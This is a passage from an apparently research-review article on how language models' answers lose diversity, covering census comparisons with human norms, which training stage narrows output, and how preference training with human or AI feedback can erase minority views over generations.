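Parikh matched 20 of the census categories to psychology norms published in 2004, which record how many participants named each item first when asked to list members of a category. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the top answer, 20 categories | 69 percent | 36 percent |
| Average number of answers with a share above 5 percent | 2.8 | 4.8 |
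| "Orange" as a fruit | 0.4 percent | 14 percent |
| "Tomato" as a vegetable | 0.2 percent | 11 percent |
| Top answer's share with one vote per model, 14 categories | 75 percent | 34 percent |
| Effective number of answers with one vote per model, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

Each person contributes one answer and each model eight, so a model that repeats itself could inflate the concentration. The last two rows show that counting only each model's most frequent answer makes the gap larger. An effective number of 2.2 means the answers are as varied as 2.2 equally common ones would be.

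About one person in seven names orange first, so the models' output is missing common human answers as well as rare ones. The drop from 14 percent among people to 0.4 percent in the models is steeper than the drop in the earlier example, where squaring every probability reduced 10 percent to 1.2 percent. Sharpening as strong as in that example is therefore plausible.

But the census measures a model's default answer, not what it knows. Every model in the panel can presumably describe an orange, and 92 percent of the models' votes went to answers that some person had also given. The result fits definitions of collapse based on the shape of a distribution, if they are applied to replies to a prompt. It has no bearing on population risk, and it can't show on its own that training removed anything.

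The human comparison is also rough. The participants were American undergraduates in about 2004, who listed as many items as they could, whereas the models had to choose one. Someone starting a list may write down whatever comes to mind, while a model choosing one item may pick the most typical example. The shared categories are more likely than most to have an obvious favourite. People were less varied than models when naming a country, because 66 percent named the United States. Parikh expects a broader population to give more varied answers than the students did, which would widen the gap.

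Some of the conformity comes from how companies run their models. Of the panel's models, 25 can answer with or without written reasoning. They averaged 1.54 bits at the default setting and 2.10 with reasoning off, so reasoning made their replies more conventional. Parikh also found that 47 of the 105 services ignored a requested temperature of 0, so for those models the census can't separate the effects of training from those of the provider's settings.

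The one-word limit seems to matter little. Without it, "oak" made up 95 percent of the tree answers instead of 94. Names are an exception, since the most common painter was Picasso in one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh in free replies. Parikh also cautions that the scores are relative to this panel, that the prompts are in English, and that one-word answers can't capture tone, style or how a model behaves in a long conversation.

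### Longer answers and the "Artificial Hivemind"

People rarely ask an assistant for a single word. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied real requests that have many good answers. They collected about 26,000 from chatbot logs and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 replies per model to each request. They used a separate embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts.

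In 79 percent of cases, replies from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models returned the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and Jiang and colleagues described the replies as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

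Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers had been compared only with the similarity between replies to different requests, which is about 0.11. (Rylan Schaeffer also led the position paper on the definitions of collapse.) That is a poor comparison because any two replies about time will be more alike than a reply about time and one about oxygen. The team instead measured the similarity between replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the replies in two ways, with a clustering program and with a language model that labeled the main idea.

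| Pairs of replies to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues report them | 81 percent | 61 percent |
| Pairs from different clusters | 61 percent | 32 percent |
| Pairs with different ideas, by a language model's labels | 54 percent | 20 percent |

Many pairs above the 0.8 threshold could therefore express different ideas, because high similarity partly reflects a shared topic, length and style. This explains much of the apparent effect but not all of it, since pairs in the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues call the remaining convergence real but smaller than it first appeared. The remaining gap is hard to interpret exactly because the original percentages come from replies by one model at a time, while the different-idea pairs appear to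 come from a pool of 43 models.

The re-examination also contains strong evidence of concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each metaphor compares time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 replies from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 replies from the original study. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the original study's replies. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but one dominant image with a long tail of rare ones is hardly more varied. Time was also among the least varied of twelve topics the team tested, which made it a favourable choice for showing concentration.

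Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts from paid online workers, but left the answers out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. In a more cautiously worded version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison between different requests as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline. The census is therefore the better evidence on whether models are narrower than people, despite its simple questions.

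### Have models become more alike over time?

If AI text on the web were making models narrower, newer models should be more alike than older ones. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the same 100 open-ended requests and on the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a shoe. They grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between replies from different companies' models.

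The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the open-ended requests. Some companies have many more models than others, so Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The trend was downward every time.

Schaeffer's objection applies here too. Patel and colleagues treated each list of uses as one text, so the distance would also shrink if newer assistants had merely settled on a common layout and length. They had no human comparison and took one reply per model and prompt. They also say they can't account for hidden links between models, such as distillation or shared training data, which are the links that matter for whether synthetic data is the cause.

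The census results are more mixed. Across six major model families, conformity rose slightly with each release, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once Parikh compared models of similar size. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist, with GPT falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude models also became more conformist until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score in the panel. The trend then partly reversed, with Opus 5 scoring 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scoring 1.98, although Opus 5.5 fell back to 1.35. DeepSeek's scores went up and down.

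The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. But steady contamination of the web by AI text would affect all developers, and it would not easily explain why one model family's trend reversed while the share of that text was growing. Each developer's own choices fit the pattern better.

### Which stage of training narrows the output?

Training on synthetic text can reduce variety. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023), an early controlled study of language models trained on synthetic text, found that diversity fell in the first synthetic generation, according to Parikh's summary. It is unclear whether this happened to commercial models. Jiang and colleagues list contamination by synthetic data as a possible reason why different companies' models sound alike, but they didn't test it.

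Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, which lets outsiders see at which stage its answers lose variety. The first stage after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of answers to make the better-rated one more likely and the other less likely. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

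Parikh gave the 96 prompts to each stage of three open models and scored the replies against the panel's answers. The figures are surprisal in bits, followed in brackets by the share of replies that match the panel's top answer.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
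| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

SFT changes the answers by far the most in all three, while DPO and reinforcement learning have little effect. In Tülu, DPO and reinforcement learning even move the answers slightly away from the panel's.

These figures overstate the narrowing at SFT, because a base model only continues text and often doesn't answer the question. Parikh therefore also took the panel's most common answers in each category, about six, and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. The base models already ranked the panel's top answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. In the larger OLMo model, SFT left this figure at 68 percent but raised the top answer's average share of the probability among these candidates from 44 to 58 percent, so on this measure SFT strengthened a preference the base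 model already had.

The preference doesn't simply follow how common a word is. "Potato" is a more common English word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. The panel's favourite was the most common English word among the answers given in only 14 of 96 categories. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have averaged 12 percent of the replies instead of 63. However, the usual example of a vegetable needn't be the most common vegetable word, and a base model could learn the usual example from human text.

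### Can fine-tuning create a new favourite?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether SFT can add a preference that the base model lacks. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on LIMA, a small set of mostly human-written questions and answers, plus 30 metaphors to teach the format "X is a Y". None of the metaphors were about the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, so its preferences must have come largely from pretraining.

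They then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. The added metaphor appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the new replies when it was already the model's most common one, but in only 1 to 12 percent when it was the sixth most common. A single implausible example, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect, and the model kept using river metaphors.

Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it is stronger than their results support. Fine-tuning did introduce the sandwich when they repeated the example five to seven times in a training set of nearly 1,000 examples. Commercial training sets contain millions of examples, and a phrase that a teacher model overuses could appear in thousands of them.

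The word "serendipity" may be such a case. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced it in 199 attempts at "Pick a word". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 percent. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, and a model-written "random word" tool in the data also returned it most often. This is the most direct trace of synthetic data in the census, but only a correlation. A word with a 1 percent chance of appearing on each attempt would be missing from 199 attempts about 14 percent of the time, so the base model may already have had a weak preference for it. DPO and reinforcement learning later reduced its share to 2 percent, so its presence in the SFT data can't explain the 46 percent in the whole panel.

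### The same method with different data

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the training data. It compares three kinds of OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters, all made from the same base model. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

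The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 percent |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 percent |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 percent |

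Think and Instruct went through the same three training stages but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early drop to its two teachers, whose answers cover only a small part of what the base model could produce. For Instruct, further training on broader data restored about 40 percent of the variety Think had lost at SFT. DPO then removed much of that restored variety, while Think had little left for DPO to remove.

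This is good evidence that narrow synthetic data reduces variety more than broad synthetic data. It isn't a comparison between synthetic and human data, since models wrote much of the material for both versions. The two versions ended up almost equally narrow, so the broader data only delayed the loss.

Some of the lost variety is harmless, since a base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, real narrowing accounted for less than 10 percent of the lost variety on one programming test, but 83 percent on a test of following instructions. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think. Think lost especially large amounts of variety on two tasks, one about contested values and one about common misconceptions, but the researchers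 say their measures can't show which perspectives disappeared.

Word counts would not have shown this narrowing. On story prompts, Think's vocabulary measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The glaucoma notes described earlier also had more varied wording but less of the content that mattered.

### Why the studies disagree about the stage

Fortier and colleagues also measured similarity at each stage of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and agree with Parikh that the output is already narrow after SFT. Parikh cites Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) as placing the main loss at preference training. Liu used a different measure, drawing ten answers to each of 790 questions and counting how often all ten had the same meaning. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 1.0 percent of questions as a base model and on 28.5 percent as the finished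 assistant. The effect varied greatly between models, at 5.5 percent for a small Llama model and only 0.5 percent for Tülu 3.

| Study | What counts as narrow | Where the largest loss appears |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh | Giving the same one-word answers as other models | SFT |
| Fortier and colleagues | One model's replies resembling each other | By the end of SFT (the base model had no comparable score) |
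| Karouzos and colleagues | One model's replies having similar meanings | SFT, with a large further loss at DPO in the Instruct version |
| Liu | All ten replies having the same meaning | Preference training, by Parikh's account |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. Liu's count changes only when the last remaining alternative disappears. If SFT reduced a model's answers from eight meanings to two, the count would stay at zero, and if DPO then reduced them from two to one, it would jump. Average similarity would change mostly at SFT. A model can also repeat itself without agreeing with other models, as Claude Fable 5 did when it answered "gouda" to all eight requests for a cheese. Karouzos and colleagues also found that how much variety is lost at DPO depends on how much remains after SFT.

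Preference training plausibly narrows a model's output because it can favour one of two equally good answers and so train the assistant to stop giving the other. The training relies on reward models, which are programs that predict human preferences. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many replies and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched human judgement less well when people considered the replies about equally good or disagreed about them.

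### Two DeepSeek models with the same base

DeepSeek V3-0324 and DeepSeek V3.2 are both built on the V3 base model, and both have synthetic reasoning data in their training history. For V3-0324, DeepSeek repeated the base model's post-training and distilled answers from its reasoning model, R1, into the new assistant. It later produced V3.2 through continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. Parikh takes this history from DeepSeek's release notes.

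Synthetic reasoning data does not always produce conformity. Both models were trained on it, but V3-0324 scores low, at 1.61 bits, while V3.2 has the third-highest score in the panel, at 3.23. On average, V3.2's answers are about a third as likely as V3-0324's to appear among the other models' replies. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7. When asked for a language, V3.2 sometimes named Esperanto or Swahili.

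Much of the difference is in how widely the models spread their probability, rather than in their first choice. At a requested temperature of 0, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, a gap about two thirds smaller. Still, the two models' most frequent answers differed in 40 categories. The contrast also held in an earlier test in which Parikh ran both models through the same hosting company.

The two models show that a developer can use synthetic reasoning data and still get varied output. The comparison doesn't rule out harm from the data, because DeepSeek changed several things at once and V3.2 might have been even more varied without that data. The original pretraining run can't explain the difference between the models, since they share it.

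### How much of the narrowing comes from synthetic data?

No study has separated the causes well enough to estimate each one's share of the lost diversity for models in general, but the OLMo results allow a rough division for one model family. The Instruct version lost 66 points of diversity, about a third of them (23) during preference training. In the Think version, the effects of preference training and reinforcement learning cancelled out, and nearly all of the net loss came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

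Synthetic fine-tuning data can explain at most the diversity lost during SFT, and probably explains much less. Some of that loss is the removal of wrong answers, and some is the base model's own preference showing once the model learns to answer questions. Fortier and colleagues saw strong favourites emerge after training on mostly human-written examples. To measure what the synthetic origin adds, researchers would have to fine-tune one copy of a base model on human-written answers and another on model-written answers to the same questions, and none of these studies did.

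AI text on the web looks like a minor cause so far. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3.5 before such text was common, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo gives the panel's favourite answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. At most, the later spread of AI text could explain that 10-point difference, and OpenAI changed much else in those years.

Pretraining heavily on synthetic text doesn't always make models give the same answers either. Microsoft reported in its *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that synthetic data made up the bulk of the model's training data, yet Phi-4 is the most divergent model in the census. Some of its unusual answers are mistakes, so it is a poor example of healthy variety.

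Most likely, pretraining largely determines which answer a model favours, and post-training determines how strongly the model favours it. Fine-tuning on the output of a few teacher models can make that preference much stronger. This supports the sceptics about the cause, because little of the observed narrowing looks like the gradual loss of diversity over generations in the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues.

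However, the base model's preferences may themselves come partly from synthetic text, since recent pretraining data contains a good deal of it. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI pretrained without synthetic text, would be a useful comparison, but it isn't in the census. The cause matters less for the next generation of models than for this one. If a developer has today's assistants write new training text from scratch, oranges will be rare in it whether synthetic data, preference training or the base model made them rare.

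## Does training on model-generated feedback remove minority values?

It does no harm if an assistant rarely names oranges, but the same narrowing would matter more in answers about organ donation, abortion or religious duty. Karouzos and colleagues found a loss of variety on contested values but couldn't tell which views had disappeared. Preference training is the obvious possible cause, because developers use it to shape such answers deliberately. Models now make some of the judgements used in this training that people used to make, a practice known as AI feedback.

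### How the feedback loop works

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With a model as the judge, it becomes a loop:

1. The current model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A judge picks the better answer. In RLHF the judge is a person. With AI feedback it is a model, usually with written instructions on what counts as better.
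3. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices, so that it can score any answer.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the new model close to its starting point.
5. The finished model, or a relative of it, judges answers for the next generation.

Anthropic described an early form of training on model-generated feedback in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). A model used principles from a short written list to judge which of two answers was less harmful, while people still judged helpfulness.

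Disagreement can disappear during the judging itself. If 100 people split 60 to 40 over two answers, the data record that split. A single model that slightly prefers the first answer may return the same verdict all 100 times, particularly at a temperature of 0, and the data then look unanimous. A developer can avoid this by recording the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Similarly, Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that when a system learns from records of its own output, how much it amplifies bias depends closely on whether its outputs behave like samples from the training data. The outputs of a judge that always returns its most probable verdict don't behave like such samples.

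### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Reinforcement learning can remove disagreement even if the data record it perfectly. The usual reward model assumes that a judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Solving for the difference gives $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the preference. For a 60/40 split this is about 0.41.

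Training then looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has moved from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With two answers, the odds are therefore

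$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the first factor is 1. With a 60/40 preference and a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7 to 1, so the trained model gives the majority's answer 98.3 percent of the time.

| Penalty weight | Minority answer's share if judges split 51/49 | If they split 60/40 | If they split 90/10 |
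|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | 48 percent | 31 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 0.1 | 40 percent | 1.7 percent | About 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 0.01 | 1.8 percent | Practically zero | Practically zero |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same result for RLHF and DPO, and concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference". It reports that developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At a weight of 0.01, a nearly even split in preferences becomes nearly unanimous.

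The training objective causes this. The model receives slightly less reward each time it gives the minority's answer, and nothing in the formula rewards it for matching the judges' proportions. Only the penalty keeps it from dropping the minority's answer entirely. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a penalty weight of 0.1 changes the judges' split exactly as a sampling temperature of 0.1 would, so the training target itself sharpens the split toward the majority.

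### What the calculation assumes

The assumption that the model starts with an even split matters least. If the starting model gave the minority's answer 90 percent of the time, the same training would still cut that to 13.5 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the judges' preferences exactly and that training reaches the best solution. Developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the target is distorted. Other kinds of imperfect training don't necessarily reduce the distortion. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. It makes a qualitative prediction that when a model can't represent the ideal solution and the penalty weight is small, training may push the model towards ever fewer valid answers.

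Some disagreement among judges isn't about values. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the example of a person who has no strong preference between two synonyms. Sharpening such a preference makes the language more monotonous but doesn't remove anyone's values. If 40 percent of the judges got the facts wrong, sharpening would improve the answers.

The assumption that matters most for values is that each answer expresses only one view, when a real answer can explain both. Suppose that judges split 60/40 over two one-sided answers to the ventilator question, but that 55 percent prefer an answer describing both positions to the majority's one-sided answer. If the model starts out equally likely to give each of the three answers and the weight is 0.1, the balanced answer would make up 88 percent of its replies after training. The minority position would then appear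 in almost nine replies out of ten, so the sharpening would have helped it. Reward training amplifies whatever its judges favour, so its effect on minority views depends largely on whether judges favour answers that mention them.

### "Preference collapse" and a proposed correction

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the case in which minority preferences are practically disregarded. Under the eight definitions, it resembles a lost tail or a lost peak in the answers to a single question. They attribute it to a lopsided starting model, not a small penalty weight. Their theory sets the weight at 1, where an even start leads to no distortion. But if the starting model gives one answer 99 percent of the time, training would raise the rare answer's share only from 1 to 1.5 percent, even if 60 percent of judges preferred it.

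Lowering the weight to 0.1 would raise the rare answer's share to 37 percent in this case, but the same weight turns an even start into the 98/2 split. No single setting solves both problems, because a large weight preserves the starting model's biases and a small one exaggerates the judges' majority.

Xiao and colleagues tested how common lopsided starts are by having two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of replies and comparing the probabilities each model assigned to them. One reply was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it looks, because the probability of a text falls with every added token, so two replies of different lengths can have very different probabilities while expressing the same view. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that length plays a part.

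Their correction, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety. Training maximises the average of

$$r(y) - \ln \pi(y)$$

and the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. A 60/40 preference then leads to 60/40 answers, whatever the starting model was like. In its pure form the method ruined OPT-1.3B, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward for variety favoured them too. Perplexity reached about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The researchers therefore applied the reward for variety only to replies that the starting model considered reasonably probable, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

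This version narrowed the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41 percent for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). Both percentages come from the penalty weight at which the correction helped most. At a weight of 0.1, the best improvement for Llama-2-7B was about 13 percent.

The corrected models also wrote much longer replies, and their output was less varied than that of the standard models, as measured by entropy. The evaluation measured success against the reward model rather than a population of people. If the reward model no longer reflects a minority view, matching its preferences more closely won't restore that view.

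### When a narrowed model becomes the judge

The distortion appears with human judges as well as AI judges, and AI feedback makes a difference only when the loop repeats. Human judges bring the same 60/40 split to every generation, but a model that has learned to almost always give one answer may pass on a more one-sided preference to the next generation.

The table shows the minority answer's share if each generation starts from a fresh base model that gives both answers equally often. The penalty weight is 0.5, which is milder than usual. The last column assumes that a model acting as a judge prefers an answer exactly as often as it gives that answer.

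| Generation | People judge every time | People judge once, then each model judges for the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| 2 | 31 percent | 16 percent |
| 3 | 31 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 4 | 31 percent | 0.15 percent |

With a weight of 0.1, the minority answer would drop from 40 percent to 1.7 percent in the first generation and practically vanish in the second, while with a weight of 1 it would stay at 40 percent indefinitely.

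*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) considers the extreme case in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. It proves that the probability of that answer approaches 1 as training proceeds, whether or not the answer is correct. The paper deals with reasoning problems, but the proof uses nothing specific to them.

This argument is weakest in assuming that a model judges answers the same way it writes them. A model that always gives the majority view first may still rate a well-argued minority answer just as highly, especially if it is instructed to judge the reasoning. Whether models used as judges do this in practice is an empirical question.

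### Whose opinions do models express?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary of the study, models often gave more than 99 percent probability to the dominant opinion.

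*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews this and later work and reports that human answers vary more than models' answers, with the largest difference for instruction-tuned models. It also notes that the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models moved closer to those of the demographic groups that had supplied the ratings. This suggests that post-training contributes to the narrowing, although these ratings came from people rather than models.

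*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could fairly represent many views. It could present all reasonable positions in one answer, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as a population. The paper presents early evidence that standard post-training may make models worse at matching a population's proportions. A model that fails at this can still have learned every minority view, so newer studies test whether it can express a group's opinions on request.

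Models have had mixed results in representing the opinions of demographic groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked five models to answer survey questions as members of different groups. Two gave answers further from the real groups' opinions than random answers would have been. The models' self-descriptions in these roles also differed systematically between groups, both in variety and in the use of words that set a group apart.

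*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports a more favourable result for GPT, Llama and Qwen models. The questions concerned gender, government and religion, and the simulated people differed in country of birth, education, religious denomination, sex or year of birth. For each of these features, the spread of attitudes differed noticeably between the two groups in more than 60 percent of pairs. The models therefore don't give every group the same opinions, but stereotypes could also produce these differences, so the result doesn't show that the opinions are accurate.

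A model might also give every member of a group the same opinion, which group averages would hide. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares base and post-trained models, warns that models may reduce groups to caricatures. It therefore measures how well a model captures the full spread of opinion within a group, not just the most common answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* adds that many reports of representative models are based on tests with a narrow range of people.

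Together, these studies suggest that models retain some knowledge of how opinions differ but can't be relied on to represent a minority's views. That weakens the case for an easy fix to the feedback loop, having a model imitate judges from many backgrounds. The studies also measure each model at only one point in time, so they can't show whether minority views are fading from one generation of models to the next.

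### Experiments over several generations

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed minority groups through chains of image models. In one set-up, each image generator learned from its predecessor's pictures. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority group's share of the generated faces eventually fell to zero. On FairFace, another collection of faces, the pictures deteriorated badly but the balance between groups survived. They concluded that the features of the original data that a chain of models will preserve are hard to predict. The deterioration was much slower when real pictures made up half of the training data.

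Another of their experiments comes closer to AI feedback. The source of pictures stayed the same, but each classifier learned from labels that its predecessor had assigned. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations and the gaps between groups widened. So a loop of judgements can do damage even if no model generates new content. When the researchers scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, as a developer with only AI judgements would have to do, accuracy was close to 100 percent and fairness was nearly perfect.

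In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked a gender stereotype in a language model over five rounds of training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, and then on biographies the model had written. In some runs the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in others it wrote a new one after seeing three real examples. Each round of training started either from the latest model or from an earlier one.

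The bias test gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model correctly identified men's professions and women's, combined across all professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. Before the first synthetic round, the gap was 13.2 points and the MMLU score was 42.1 percent.

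| Training text | Gap after one more round | Gap at the end | MMLU at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human biographies again | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Continuations, from the latest model | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| New biographies, from the latest model | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Continuations, from an earlier model | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| New biographies, from an earlier model | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

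In the first round, the gender gap widened in all four synthetic runs, while MMLU scores stayed between 40.6 and 42.2. This is the best evidence that stereotypes can grow before abilities decline. By the end of the run with new biographies from an earlier model, the gap for attorneys had grown from 20.5 to 49.7 points in favour of men.

Proskurina and colleagues also cite improving perplexity as a sign that bias grows unnoticed, but they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, where a model that imitates itself will do well. The later rounds are harder to interpret. MMLU scores also fell in the all-human run, so repeated training on a small set of biographies does damage by itself. In one run the gap went from 17.4 to 14.2 to 18.3 in consecutive rounds, and the results have no error ranges. In the only run where the gap returned almost to its starting value, the final model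 did no better than guessing on MMLU.

A chain of models doesn't always drift towards the views that were most common at the start. Jarvis and colleagues describe a study in which Wang et al. (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on a balanced collection of American news. The model came to favour right-leaning media. If the collection really was balanced, the lean must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the model's earlier training.

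These experiments are far from commercial practice. The models are small, most runs add no fresh human data, and nobody filters the output for quality. None of the experiments includes a reward model, and apart from the news study, they track faces, digits and job stereotypes rather than moral or political views. They show that a group can fare worse over repeated rounds of training on model output while some common measurements look good, but they don't provide a rate of loss that applies to an assistant trained on AI feedback.

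### Languages and communities with little text

Jarvis and colleagues make the broadest claim about who would lose most, arguing in a position paper that model collapse will reach poorly resourced communities first and most severely. Their only new evidence is one preliminary measurement. They used GPT-2 to score sentences in several languages and found that it predicted English and French more easily than Indonesian and Albanian. After they added text that the model had generated in each language, perplexity fell for every language, and the languages' scores began to overlap.

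The result is weak evidence of erosion, because a model finds its own output easy to predict, so adding that output would lower perplexity in any language even if nothing had disappeared. GPT-2 was also trained mainly on English. The paper's caption and main text give different sample sizes, and the languages that shifted most, Swedish and Polish, were not the ones with the least text in the comparison. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary and say they present it only in support of their position.

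The forecast is based on how fast human and AI text are each expected to grow. The amount of human text a community puts online depends on its resources, but almost anyone can generate text cheaply with AI. If AI text grows with population and human text with wealth, the synthetic share will be highest in the languages of poorer communities. Jarvis and colleagues also allow that the synthetic share could turn out to be the same everywhere, in which case large languages might even be affected first.

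They also expect synthetic text to be a poor substitute for missing human text. Using the linear theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, they estimate that cutting error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is human, but a hundred times as much if a tenth is synthetic. These figures come from a simplified model whose result depends on how good the synthetic text is. Even so, small communities might have to publish synthetic text just to keep their language visible in mixed datasets, which would degrade their own data.

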